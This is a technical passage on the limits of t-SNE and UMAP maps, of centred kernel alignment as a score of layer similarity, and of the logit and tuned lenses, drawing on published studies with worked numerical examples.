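The formula explains two common distortions. If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another, d and σ are both ten times as large, so the similarities are the same and the two clusters look about equally big. Gaps between clusters are unreliable because the similarity is practically zero whether points are 10 or 50 widths apart, which leaves the method with almost no information about which gap is larger.

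Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, made t-SNE maps of artificial data whose structure they knew:

| What the map showed | What the data contained |
|---|---|
| Two clusters of about the same size | One cluster ten times as spread out as the other |
| Three evenly spaced clusters, at low perplexity | One pair of clusters five times as far apart as another pair |
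| Distinct clumps, at perplexity 2 | Random noise with no clusters |
| A ring around a small cluster, at perplexity 50 | A loose cloud with a tight cluster at its centre |
| A broken loop in three of five runs, at perplexity 2 | One closed, knotted loop |

Changing the perplexity sometimes corrects the map, but there is no general rule for choosing the value. A perplexity of 50 showed the gaps between the three clusters correctly when each had 50 points, but none of the settings tried did when each had 200. Making the map several times isn't a sufficient check either. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that maps of some datasets change from run to run, while maps of others are extremely stable even though they overfit noise.

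### How much of the neighbourhood survives

Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the map. The Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is the proportion of distinct cells that appear on only one of them, averaged above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists share about 14 of 30 neighbours, so the maps lost more than half. Part of this loss came from an earlier step that reduces the data to a few dozen dimensions, but the distance between the maps and the reduced data was even higher, above 0.8, which corresponds to at most 10 shared neighbours.

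The maps also distorted larger-scale relationships. Their rankings of how close cell types were to each other had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the original rankings. In a standard set of digit images, the map put some images in the wrong digit's cluster, although a classifier can separate the digits accurately in more dimensions.

Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, to show how arbitrary the maps are. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances within and between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

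Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that these measures are inadequate. They accept that the maps don't preserve distances, but they measure how well neighbourhoods and classes survive and find that the maps contain biologically relevant information. They are right that the elephant proves little, because a measure of distances can't detect what t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep. Even sharing 10 of 30 neighbours is far better than chance, since a map that placed 10,000 cells at random would keep an average of 0.09 of a cell's 30 neighbours.

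A tight cluster of dogs on a two-dimensional map of a layer is reasonable evidence that the layer gives dogs similar activations. A dog cluster that is closer to the cat cluster than to the car cluster is much weaker evidence that the layer's activations for dogs are more like those for cats than those for cars.

### How often people misuse the maps

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on tools for exploring data visually. Of these, 75 used t-SNE, 31 used UMAP, and 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. Earlier benchmarks and user studies suggest that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for comparing distances, densities or how well classes separate. Many papers used them for those comparisons anyway, including some published after the 2016 guide by Wattenberg and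 colleagues. Three of the 12 users interviewed said they chose UMAP because reviewers might criticise a less familiar method.

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that misinterpretation was common in these fields too. The most common use, in 65% of the papers, was comparing clusters, and researchers often read meaning into gaps that their method doesn't preserve. Many also treated a map as an informal test, and if known groups appeared separate, they took this as confirmation that their measurements could distinguish the groups.

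These figures count risky uses, which don't always lead to false conclusions. A researcher who compares gaps on a t-SNE map may still be right about the data. The problem also isn't specific to t-SNE and UMAP, since Jeon and colleagues classify as misuse about half of the uses of two older methods that preserve distances better. Neither review focused on maps of network layers, and the rate of misuse for those maps is unknown.

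People usually defend the maps as a source of hypotheses. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) accepts this use but advises checking every insight by experiment. Chari and Pachter think the maps are poor even for exploration, because the user has to work out the method's quirks and the data's structure at the same time. Their objection is weaker for neural networks, where checking is easy. If a map puts huskies next to wolves, a researcher can compute the distances in the full layer in seconds. Software can also display the distortion on the map itself, as *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* proposes. A false cluster does little harm if the researcher checks it. Real structure that the map hides is a bigger problem, because nobody will think to test for it.

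### One number for two layers

To compare layers, researchers often draw a grid with one square for each pair of layers and colour it by how similar they are. The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each pair of inputs i and j, one subtracts every neuron's average activation, multiplies the two inputs' activations neuron by neuron, and adds up the products. This gives a table K for one layer and a table L for the other. The score is

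CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with the sums taken over all pairs of inputs. It is 1 if both layers find the same inputs similar to the same degree, and 0 if the tables have nothing in common. The layers can have different numbers of neurons. If each has only one, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between them.

There is a good case for CKA. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), it reliably matches corresponding layers in networks of the same design trained from different random starts, which several other measures fail to do. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) used CKA charts to show when extra depth harms a network.

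A single input can greatly change the CKA score. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 for each of ten dogs and 0 for each of ten cars, and the network answers "dog" when the output is above 1. A second network is identical except that its neuron outputs 20 for one of the dogs. Both networks give the same answer for all twenty inputs, but the CKA between the two neurons is only 0.20.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved more generally that if some of the points in a layer move far enough together in any direction, CKA falls to a limit that is usually low, even if a later layer ignores that direction. They tested this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. When they moved the activations for one class away from the others, CKA between the original and altered activations dropped to almost 0, although the same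 simple classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the activations for one image out of 10,000 had a similar effect, but only when they moved very far.

They also trained the network to produce similarity charts of their choice and to keep its answers the same. The charts came to resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, while accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. CKA can also be misleadingly high. The early layers of a trained network had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained one, although their filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification.

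Few people would deliberately manipulate a CKA chart, but outliers can also distort one. Davari and colleagues, who say they don't mean to cast doubt on all work that uses CKA, cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues which found that large blocks of similar layers in the charts of big networks came from a few dominant inputs. One reason is that CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains. A direction with ten times the variance counts about a hundred times as much.

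CKA also depends on the number of inputs. With many neurons and few inputs, the standard score approaches 1 even for unrelated random data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this with a debiased version. With enough inputs, the score is stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found stable values for every pair of models across 500 samples of 10,000 images. But even a stable score can mislead about function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their CKA approaches zero.

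Researchers who replace CKA still have to decide what "similar" should mean. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a newer measure that stays at about 0.78 when the points move apart as in the tests by Davari and colleagues. This stability is a drawback if the move affects later layers and an advantage otherwise. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and stating what kind of similarity each one measures.

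### Reading words from the middle of a model

A language model turns its last residual stream into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to an earlier layer:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h)W

where h is the residual stream at that layer, LayerNorm rescales it, and W converts it into word scores. The result is usually a chart with a row for each layer and a column for each token, showing the top word in each cell. It looks like a record of the model changing its mind.

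The method works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half of the layers was often the word the model had just read, not a plausible next word. This may fairly indicate what those layers hold, but it is wrong to read it as the model's prediction so far.

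The logit lens leaves out everything that later layers would add, which causes errors if they add the same vector whatever the text. Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that the residual stream is (4, 2), where the first number is the score for "cat" and the second for "dog". The lens shows "cat". If the remaining layers always add (−3, 0), the final scores are (1, 2) and the model outputs "dog". The lens can also be wrong because layers may represent the same information in different directions, as if the two numbers had swapped places.

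Belrose and colleagues correct both problems with the tuned lens:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

In the example, b would be (−3, 0), and A could swap the numbers back. The tuned lens uses a separate A and b for each layer, trained to make the lens's word probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible, while the model itself stays unchanged. The original lens favoured some words so strongly that its average predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced this bias and predicted the next word better in every model family tested. A correction trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, which fits the finding that neurons keep roughly the same meaning across much of a model.

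The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it might compute an answer that the model itself hasn't reached at that layer. To test this, Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most affected the lens's output, and found that removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses, but not that the model has already turned that information into a prediction. Both lenses also express everything as a next word, so if a layer records that a quotation is still open, this may not appear in either chart until the closing mark is due.
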